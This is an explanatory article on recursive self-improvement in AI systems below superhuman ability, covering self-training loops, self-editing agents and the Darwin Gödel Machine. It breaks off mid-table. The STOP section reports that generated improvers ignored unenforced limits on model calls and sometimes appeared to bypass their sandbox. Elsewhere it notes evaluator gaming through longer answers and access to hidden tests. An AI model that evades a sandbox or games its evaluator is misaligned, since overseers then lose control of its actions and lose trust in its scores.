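# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems below superhuman ability, and how it is governed

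## What a self-improvement loop is and why it does not need a superhuman system

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a changed version of itself, which then helps make the next one. The idea dates from the 1960s, when it concerned hypothetical machines smarter than any person. In the 2020s, engineers began building working parts of this process from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These parts run on sub-superhuman systems, meaning systems that are no better than the best human experts at improving AI. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is still sub-superhuman in this sense because it cannot do AI research.

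A model is a large mathematical function. A language model takes in text and returns text. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the function, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs score well on some measure, such as how accurately the model predicts the next word of a document. The network architecture is the layout of the function: how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how they connect. Engineers normally choose the architecture before training starts.

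*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, gives working definitions for the other parts of the loop. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing and acting until it reaches a stopping point, so a model that answers one question and halts is not an agent. The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It consists of the standing instructions (prompts), the tools, the memory and the code that controls them. Both people and the agent running inside the harness can read and edit it. An evaluator is whatever scores a candidate change. It may be a program that checks mathematical proofs, a suite of software tests, a reward model (a second model trained to predict which outputs deserve a high score), an AI judge or a person.

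### The loop in four steps

A self-improvement loop repeats the same cycle:

1. Propose a change to the system.
2. Test the changed version with an evaluator.
3. Keep the change or discard it.
4. Run the changed system, which takes part in the next round.

Suppose a programming agent keeps losing its place in long files, so it writes itself a tool that displays only the lines it requests. The new version solves 34 of 100 programming problems, compared with 31 for the old version, so the developers' script saves the new code. In the next round, the agent uses the tool to read its own source files, which makes them easier to edit. The loop is recursive because a change made in one cycle helps the agent make changes in later cycles. If the agent had improved only its French, the gain would have lasted but would have done little to help with the next edit.

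A self-improvement loop requires the third step to leave a lasting change. A chatbot that rereads a draft and corrects it has proposed and tested a change, but the correction disappears when the conversation ends. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement and distinguishes it from persistent adaptation, where updates carry over into later interactions. It uses a third term, recursive development, for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. By that standard, showing recursion requires evidence of how a change affected later rounds, which a higher benchmark score does not provide.

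### From proof to testing

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. This argument is the origin of the term "intelligence explosion". The conclusion follows easily when the starting point is a machine that capable, but the argument does not show that a self-improvement loop needs one.

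*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Yudkowsky expected an early seed AI to be poor at this and to work on small parts of itself, using "simple and clear-cut performance metrics supplied by the programmers". That description fits much of the engineering of the 2020s fairly well. He did not expect self-improvement at this stage to sustain itself. Human programmers would do most of the improving for some time, and one improvement could make a second possible without making a third possible.

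Yudkowsky also distinguished weakly from strongly self-improving processes. In a weak process, a roughly constant improver works on a growing stock of material. Human culture grew this way, as accumulated knowledge made further knowledge easier to get while human brains stayed much the same. In a strong process, the improvements feed back into the improver. He argued that we should not expect the two to follow the same curve, and that the exponential growth of human culture is therefore no guide to how a self-modifying AI would develop.

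The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs about the machine's own code. The designers write down axioms describing the hardware, the initial software, what they know of the environment, and a utility function. A typical choice of utility is the expected total of future rewards from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life T:

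u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher generates rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. The machine switches to a rewrite only after proving that switching now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, so switching must also give higher utility than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber calls the result globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

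The machine must ignore every change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Some improvements cannot be proved even in principle, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. Many more cannot be proved in practice because the machine lacks the time and memory. Schmidhuber later acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical implementations did not yet exist.

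Two decades later, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting but dropped the requirement to prove that each change is an improvement. Their reason is that a change's effect depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the task. Even an extra tool for running tests, which seems an obvious gain for a programming agent, may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. The effect can't be derived from axioms, so it has to be measured by trying the change.

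In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature and writes the feature into its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the parents of later agents. The underlying model's weights never change. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The model doing the rewriting was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not superhuman at AI engineering.

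Calling this recursive also requires assuming, as Zhang and colleagues explicitly do, that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is better at reprogramming itself. The assumption is reasonable because editing its own code is a programming task, but a higher benchmark score makes this likely without proving it.

### Why modest ability is enough

Once a test does the selecting, the proposer no longer has to be right very often. Let one proposal in 100 be a real improvement, and let the test be perfect. A single proposal fails with probability 0.99. If the proposals are independent, 300 of them all fail with probability 0.99^300, which is about 0.05. The chance of finding at least one real improvement is therefore

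1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent, and the average haul is three.

For any success rate p, the same calculation gives about 3/p proposals for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An expert who is right one time in ten needs 29 attempts, while a system that is right one time in 1,000 needs about 3,000. The weaker system can still cost less overall if each attempt is cheap enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, similarly argues that systems no better than people at AI research could still speed it up, because developers can run many copies at high speed.

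It is unclear how much of this trial and error happens in real systems. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) observes that papers on self-editing agents report gains at the end of a run and comparisons that remove one component at a time. Neither shows whether any single edit was aimed at the failure that prompted it. The published gains could therefore come from agents that diagnose their own faults well, or from agents that make many loosely aimed edits and keep those that score well on the benchmark.

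The arithmetic overstates how well the loop works in practice. Real proposals are not independent, and a model that proposes the same bad idea 300 times has in effect proposed it once. If p is zero, more searching doesn't help. Testing also costs money. Running an edited harness on a few dozen tasks is cheap, but testing a change to the training process may mean training a model. Zhang and colleagues confined their agents' changes to the harness partly for that reason.

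The perfect test is the most generous assumption. Suppose instead that the test passes every real improvement but also 5 per cent of the useless changes. Out of 300 proposals, the loop now keeps three real improvements and about 15 useless ones, so roughly five in six of the changes it keeps are worthless or harmful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework between proof and plain testing. It accepts a change only with a statistical certificate that the change improves a specified score, and it spreads one allowance for error over the whole run instead of renewing it with each update. The guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's and covers only that score. A strict allowance also means rejecting some real improvements and running more tests.

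A self-improvement loop does not need a brilliant proposer, but it does need an evaluator that can tell better from worse. This is easy in chess, where the rules determine who won. AlphaZero, a program that trained on games against itself, reached superhuman play with a design that stayed fixed throughout. Most of the work of improving an AI system has no such clear measure of success.

### Who sets the standard, and who checks

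Because the evaluator is so important, Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on it. Bounded improvement uses a fixed evaluator outside the system, such as a proof checker or a set of tests that the system cannot alter. It tends to converge, and outsiders can measure it. Open-ended improvement can also change the evaluator or the method of improvement, so nothing outside the loop has to stay fixed. For example, a programming agent's improvement is bounded if it raises its score on a fixed set of problems. It becomes more open-ended if the agent can also rewrite the problems or the rule for deciding which versions are kept.

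The border between bounded and unbounded self-improvement is not sharp. "Darwin Gödel Machine" uses "open-ended evolution" in its subtitle to mean a search that keeps unusual versions in case they prove useful later. Its agents can rewrite the code they use to rewrite code, so part of the method changes. But the benchmark and the procedure for choosing parents stay fixed, which keeps the system bounded.

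The survey's other distinction is loop closure, the degree to which a loop proposes, tests and applies changes without human review. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as a programmer does when accepting or rejecting an AI tool's suggestions. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal determines which changes are selected, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes without human review.

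A closed loop, which can run with nobody watching, may still be bounded rather than open-ended, as when a program tunes its own code overnight against a fixed speed test. Chen and colleagues worry most about a closed loop that rewrites its own definition of "better", but they find little published work on it. Nearly all of the papers they gathered study bounded improvement, mostly with people auditing the results. The survey covers work inside AI companies only as far as the companies publish it. Its sample also leans towards recent work, and a single annotator corrected the automatic sorting. The survey also ranks evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom.

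### A dispute over the word

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has no agreed meaning, even among the companies that say they are approaching it. Some use the term whenever AI helps improve models, and others only when AI does the improving autonomously, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that on a grounded view a kind of RSI had been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next.

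Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic's models by then wrote most of its new code, but the company adds, "We are not there yet." OpenAI has written of "aligned, full RSI", which implies that RSI can also be partial. When OpenAI published a post on the subject that September without spelling out the acronym, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that RSI seemed to be the company's "new AGI", after artificial general intelligence, an older goal with an equally loose definition.

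Genewein and colleagues define recursive improvement broadly, as AI facilitating its own research and development, which leads to improved systems that can facilitate the research still more. "Self" means only that the process refers back to itself. The definition covers weak, non-autonomous loops, which they judge are "arguably already at play", and fully autonomous improvement, which they think could bring the most dramatic change. Their examples of weak loops include automated searches for network architectures and AI-assisted chip design. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows the improving system to be a whole research arrangement of people, agents, evaluators and computers. It requires each cycle to add to the capacity for further improvement, so more AI participation alone is not enough.

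Under the criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system shows recursive gain when its successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. This criterion is easy to confuse with autonomy, but the two are separate. A loop that ran without human involvement and stalled after three rounds would fail the test, while a research group in which people made every decision could pass it if the group's tools made each new generation of AI less work to build.

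In November 2026 Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguished weak recursion from strong recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when ironworkers used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened; even people do not design their children's brains. (Yudkowsky makes a similar-sounding distinction, but his depends on whether the improver itself gets better, not on whether it works alone.) Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion, and he uses this distinction to argue against bans on using AI to build AI.

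The Darwin Gödel Machine falls in the wide gap between his two definitions. Its agents wrote changes to their own code and submitted them to an automatic test, so they contributed much more to their successors than a railway contributes to the next one. But none of them planned a successor to the model it ran on.

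## Training a model on its own outputs

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the software around a model but not the model's weights. Self-training changes the weights and usually leaves the network architecture and training code as engineers wrote them. It uses the same cycle of proposing, testing and keeping, but applies it to answers instead of software edits. The model answers a large set of questions, sometimes several times each, and the training program keeps only the answers that score best. Training then adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely, and the adjusted model answers the next set of questions.

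Most of the improvement comes from filtering, because a model trained on an unfiltered sample of its own answers would only learn to do what it already does. Filtering adds information about which answers were good. When the evaluator is a proof checker or an answer key, that information comes from outside the model.

### STaR, followed through one sum

Language models tend to solve problems better when they write out their reasoning first. Collecting thousands of human-written examples of reasoning is expensive, but questions with known answers are much easier to find. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed how a model could write the reasoning itself. They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, a handful of worked examples.

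For example, the prompt shows the model some worked additions, followed by the sum 47 + 85. The model writes 7 + 5 = 12, puts down 2 and carries 1, but then leaves out the carry, writes 4 + 8 = 12 and answers 122. The program rejects this attempt because the stored answer is 132. It then prompts the model again, with 132 included as a hint. With the hint, the model writes 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and reaches 132. The program keeps this working but removes the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided.

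Each cycle does this for 10,000 sums. GPT-J then trains on all the working that led to a right answer, and the resulting model, now more likely to include the carry, attempts the next 10,000. Training restarts from the original GPT-J every time, so each cycle passes on only a better set of worked answers. *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that some of STaR's successors also restart from the base model, while others keep training the latest weights.

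Zelikman and colleagues show that the filter approximates a standard method from reinforcement learning, which is training that makes rewarded outputs more probable. For question x, let r be the model's reasoning, a its answer and y the stored answer. The loop tries to raise the expected number of right answers, J, and the direction in which it should move the weights is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(a = y) · ∇ log p(r, a | x) ]

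The term 1(a = y) equals one when the answer is right and zero when it is wrong, so a question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing. The loop stalls once only such questions remain, which the hints are meant to prevent. The formula's value also depends on the reasoning r only through the answer it leads to.

GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1 per cent to 32 per cent after one cycle with hints. After 16 cycles, it got 89.5 per cent of sums right on numbers of one to five digits. The same model reached 76.3 per cent when trained on answers without working. Without hints, the model was generally poor at sums of one length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter.

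The gains were smaller on harder material. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent, about level with a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it rose from 3.1 to 10.1 per cent after 36 cycles without hints, and ten more cycles with hints raised it only to 10.7 per cent. By then the model could use only 28.7 per cent of the available problems for training.

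Right answers can also come from bad reasoning. A guess on a five-way multiple-choice question is right a fifth of the time, and when it is, the loop trains the model on whatever reasoning came with it. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts at the arithmetic problems, the written working degenerated into nonsense and the model stopped improving. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training also often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

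### A model that grades its own answers

A request such as "explain this contract to my mother" has no answer key. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, and called the result M1.

In each later cycle, a separate fixed model wrote new requests. M1 produced four answers to each request and graded every answer out of five, three times. The program averaged each answer's grades and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusted M1's weights to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair, which produced M2. M2 then did the same to produce M3. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first used only the seed data, so the model trained on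 its own grades twice.

| Measure (per cent) | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading pairs of answers | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |

The loop is recursive because M2 was a slightly better judge than M1 (second row), so it could choose better training data for M3. But accuracy on the two tests with definite answers fell in both cycles, and the answers more than doubled in average length. The added length may have inflated the win rate, because AI judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models when they compared 50 sets of answers by hand, without knowing which model wrote which. They still called the results preliminary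 and expected the effect to level off.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper from 2026, analyses a simplified version of such a loop, in which the reward for answer y to question x is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Under this rule, if a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the first gets the higher reward whether or not it is true. Yuan and colleagues' judge writes out a grade instead of using a probability, so the equation does not describe their system exactly. It still shows that training in any loop with no outside check can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate.

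### A model that sets its own problems

STaR stalled when it ran out of problems at the right level of difficulty. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write the problems as well, and used the programming language Python to check them. One model plays both proposer and solver:

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it, say a program that doubles a number and adds one, with the input 4.
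2. Python runs the program and records the output, 9. It rejects programs that crash, that use certain risky packages, or that give different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver sees part of the problem and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 9, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Python checks the solver's answer by running code.
5. Training updates the shared weights using rewards for both roles.

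The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1; otherwise reward = 1 − s

A problem that the solver gets right one time in four earns the proposer a reward of 0.75, while a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. This pushes the proposer towards problems that the solver can only just solve, and the problems get harder as the solver improves.

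Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with seven billion weights. Its average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every training problem was about code. Each training step is a small cycle, so the loop has no long separate rounds. On tests resembling the training problems, a three-billion-weight version levelled off at around 200 steps, while the versions with seven and 14 billion kept improving. On the wider benchmarks, the three versions gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, from smallest to largest. The method added only 3.2 points to Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 4.5 from training on human-written mathematics problems.

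The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the training loop; the base models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. In a run on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, most of the gain came from practising on problems with reliable answers rather than from learning to set problems. The untrained model scored 39.8, a version that never trained the problem-proposer scored 45.4, and the full method scored 46.8.

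In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) split the two roles between separate copies of one base model. The Challenger earns reward for questions near the limit of the Solver's ability, and the Solver earns reward for answering them. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests after three rounds, and that the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. R-Zero has no code executor, unlike Absolute Zero, with which it is often grouped. *LongZero* (2026) describes R-Zero's check as coming from the two models' joint development. This lets R-Zero handle questions that Python cannot settle, but gives a weaker guarantee that the answers it trains on are right.

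Scores from inside such a loop are hard to interpret. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, shows the Solver's training accuracy dropping sharply each time the Challenger supplies a new batch. The new questions are harder, so accuracy can fall even if the Solver is improving. Measuring its improvement requires a test that stays the same from round to round.

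Much of the work of 2026 applies this design to new areas. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends it to models that read images, adding a third role that writes code to draw the images. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reports that they match or exceed agents trained on curated questions. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a Judge to the Challenger and Solver. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) instead replaces the trained Challenger with a frozen model that generates problems, then selects those that are hard for the current Solver. Skipping the Challenger's training seems sensible, given how little proposer training added in Absolute Zero.

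The survey by Chen and colleagues places 340 papers in this family of training loops. They observe that, across the field, demonstrated improvements are stronger when the evaluator is stronger. The results above fit that pattern. The model that practised against Python gained 15 points in mathematics, while the model that graded itself got worse at word problems.

### A model that writes its own training data

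*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model reads new material and writes a "self-edit" to train on. The self-edit can contain training examples, instructions for the training run, or both. An inner loop trains a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy. An outer loop rewards self-edits that improved the result, so that the model learns to write better ones.

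In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read short passages and then answered questions about them with the text removed. Its self-edits were lists of facts and implications drawn from each passage. Without training on the passages, it answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly, and training on the raw text raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Training on its first self-edits, written before any rounds of the outer loop, gave 39.7 per cent. After two rounds, its self-edits raised the score to 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent from notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds helped less and less.

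The second experiment let the model choose how to train. It used Llama-3.2-1B and puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which a solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. For each puzzle, the model chose from options such as whether to rotate or flip the examples, how large the training steps should be and how many passes to make. Its self-edits succeeded 20 per cent of the time before the outer loop and 72.5 per cent after it. The gain is large, but the test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so 72.5 per cent means 29 successes in 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with a configuration designed by people.

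Scoring one self-edit in SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to train and test a model to do it. Repeated edits also interfered with one another, and performance on earlier passages gradually declined as the model learned new ones. The method depends on people for its evaluator, since every passage comes with questions and reference answers.

SEAL comes closer than the other methods to changing the training process, but the model only chooses settings from options that people wrote. It cannot add options or change the training code. All five systems keep the network architecture fixed, but they differ in where the problems and scores come from. STaR takes both from people. Absolute Zero writes its own problems and uses Python to check the answers. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model scores its own answers, so training also changes the judge.

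### New ability, or better use of old ability

All these loops select from answers that the model produced, so they may add no ability and only make the model more likely to give answers it could already have reached. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Absolute Zero uses the same kind of training, but the problems in this study were set by people. Several of the study's authors also worked on Absolute Zero.

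Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent, and training raises A to 60 per cent but lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 5.5 to 30 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving B, so its average score is about 96 per cent. The trained model never solves B, so it cannot score above 50 per cent with any number of attempts.

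Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using open models of up to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the score for a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while the score for 256 attempts kept falling. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

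Lucky guesses over 256 attempts cannot explain much of the result, at least on the benchmark of school word problems. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest of these problems that the models had solved. The base model had answered 25 of them, and for 24 at least one of its solutions was sound. A distilled model, which is trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that training can widen a model's range when the material comes from outside the model.

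*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if a curriculum controls which problems it sees during training. Both papers could be right. Yue and colleagues tested the methods in use in early 2025, mostly on fixed sets of problems. They left open whether much longer training would change the outcome, and suggested that better exploration, or practice on tasks with many rounds of interaction, might. Absolute Zero's scores do not settle the question, because they come from one attempt per problem.

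The objection is strongest against loops that receive no new information. SEAL does receive it, because its passages contain outside facts that the untrained model could not reliably recall. STaR's hints also add information, but less of it. Knowing the answer lets the model find reasoning it would rarely have produced otherwise, and the next model learns to produce that reasoning without the hint.

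Whether a model "could already have reached" a result is also a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing at random would write any proof, given an astronomical number of attempts. Suppose a task takes ten steps in a row and a model gets each step right one time in ten. It will complete the task once in ten billion attempts. If practice on the individual steps raises its success rate on each to eight in ten, it will complete the whole task about 11 per cent of the time. The model can then do a task that it could not do in practice before, without having learned any new step. STaR's progress from short sums to longer ones without hints looks like a small instance of this.

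So making a model more reliable at what it can already do may be enough to produce useful gains, including in the skills that later cycles depend on. The falling scores at 256 attempts are more worrying for a loop that must run for many cycles, because each cycle learns only from the correct answers the current model produces. If the model's success rate on a problem drops to zero, the next cycle has no correct answers to that problem to learn from.

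## Agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

An agent can improve while its model's weights stay frozen, because much of its performance depends on the harness. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file. To fix one line of a 2,000-line file, the model had to write out all 2,000 lines, and a slip in any of the others could create a new bug. Zhang and colleagues describe how later agents gave themselves a tool that displays chosen lines and replaces a single passage. This gave the model fewer chances to make a mistake, although its underlying programming ability was unchanged.

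The same applies to the rest of the harness. An agent can reword its standing instructions, keep notes on earlier attempts, or change its control code so that it tries each problem several times and submits the best answer. According to Chen and colleagues, these changes can accumulate indefinitely, while weight updates made during use typically last for only one session.

### STOP: a program that improves programs

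Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a very small version of this loop. Its central part is an "improver", a short program that takes a scoring function u, a piece of code s and a language model L. It asks the model for several better versions of the code, scores them and returns the best one:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The improver I is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself if it has a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues had each improver work on a set D of ordinary tasks, and averaged the scores of the code it produced:

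û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

In round t, the current improver receives this score and its own source code, and returns its replacement:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string had a label showing whether a hidden subset of its bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and a few labels were wrong. The code had to label new strings correctly. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use various search methods, such as building on a shortlist of the best attempts. Zelikman and colleagues then gave one improved version five other tasks without further tuning. It beat the original on all five, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a logic problem.

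With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3 per cent or more, even though GPT-3.5 had started ahead of GPT-4, scoring 65 per cent with the original improver against GPT-4's 61 per cent. Its ideas were generally reasonable, but the code that implemented them was often too simple or wrong. Some of the improvers it wrote replaced bits of text at random, which did little damage to a short puzzle solution but ruined the longer code of the improver itself.

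To run this loop, a model therefore seems to need at least the ability to write working code as long and complex as the loop's own program. But the minimum ability also depends on the loop's design. STOP kept only the latest improver, so a damaged improver had to repair itself. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a better starting harness and a larger budget might make up for a weaker model. They compared three models on one task, which is too little evidence to locate the threshold.

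STOP's improver also selected programs that ignored the limits on model calls when those limits were not strictly enforced, because these programs scored better. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvers, 0.42 per cent of GPT-4's and 0.12 per cent of GPT-3.5's appeared to bypass the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the code. Adding a warning to the code did not reduce either rate.

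### The Darwin Gödel Machine as an algorithm

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a complete programming agent and keeps an archive of earlier versions. The archive starts with one agent. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for high scorers that have few children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
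3. **Edit the code.** The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. **Update the archive.** The program adds any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

The odds in step 1 depend on the agent's score α, written as a fraction, and on n, its number of working children. Its weight in the draw is

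w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and already has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets about 0.27, so the program is nearly three times as likely to choose it. Every agent can still be chosen unless its score is perfect. This matters because a useful change may lower the score at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents.

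A run of 80 iterations on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost roughly $350. The run produced 80 child agents, about half of which could still edit code.

The rise from 20 to 50 per cent was measured on at most 200 of the 500 tasks in the version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues used. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, the rise was from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some shrinkage is normal, because a score on 50 tasks can easily be off by six or seven points through luck, and a search that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one.

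To see which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version (per cent of tasks solved) | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, always edit the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

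The third row tests the effect of recursion. In that version, improved agents never edited anything, yet the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full method. An editor that never improved could therefore produce nearly two-thirds of the gain. Letting the agents edit themselves added the other 11 points, but the full method cost more than twice as much as the runs without self-editing or without an archive, which cost about $10,000 each. Equal spending might have narrowed the gap. Removing the archive reduced the gain much more, because every poor edit became the starting point for the next one.

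Many of the improvements also worked outside the setting that produced them. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench harness, it solved 59.5 per cent of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent in the original harness. The same harness raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, although the search had never used Polyglot. This is good evidence against simple memorisation, which was possible because o1 could read SWE-bench's hidden tests when it diagnosed failures. The harness evolved on Polyglot, which had been tuned with o3-mini taking the tests, transferred less well. With either of two Claude models, it beat the original harness by little more than one percentage point.

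### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine that a higher-scoring agent is also better at reprogramming itself. The paper compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). In SICA, the best agent so far always makes the next edit. Benchmark performance counts for half of an agent's rating, and cost and running time count for a quarter each.

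Wang and colleagues propose judging an agent by its whole line of descent. They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and estimate the clade's promise by pooling every test result in it:

estimate = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children pass 24 and 18. The clade, meaning A and its children, passes 72 of 180, or 40 per cent. Agent B passes 24 of 60, and its children pass 33 and 36, so its clade passes 93 of 180, or about 52 per cent. A search guided by the agents' own scores would favour A, while one guided by the clade measure would favour B.

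After each run, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation, across all agents, between the measure guiding the search and the best score among each agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The weighted figures give more influence to agents with more test results.

| Measure guiding the search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
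|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
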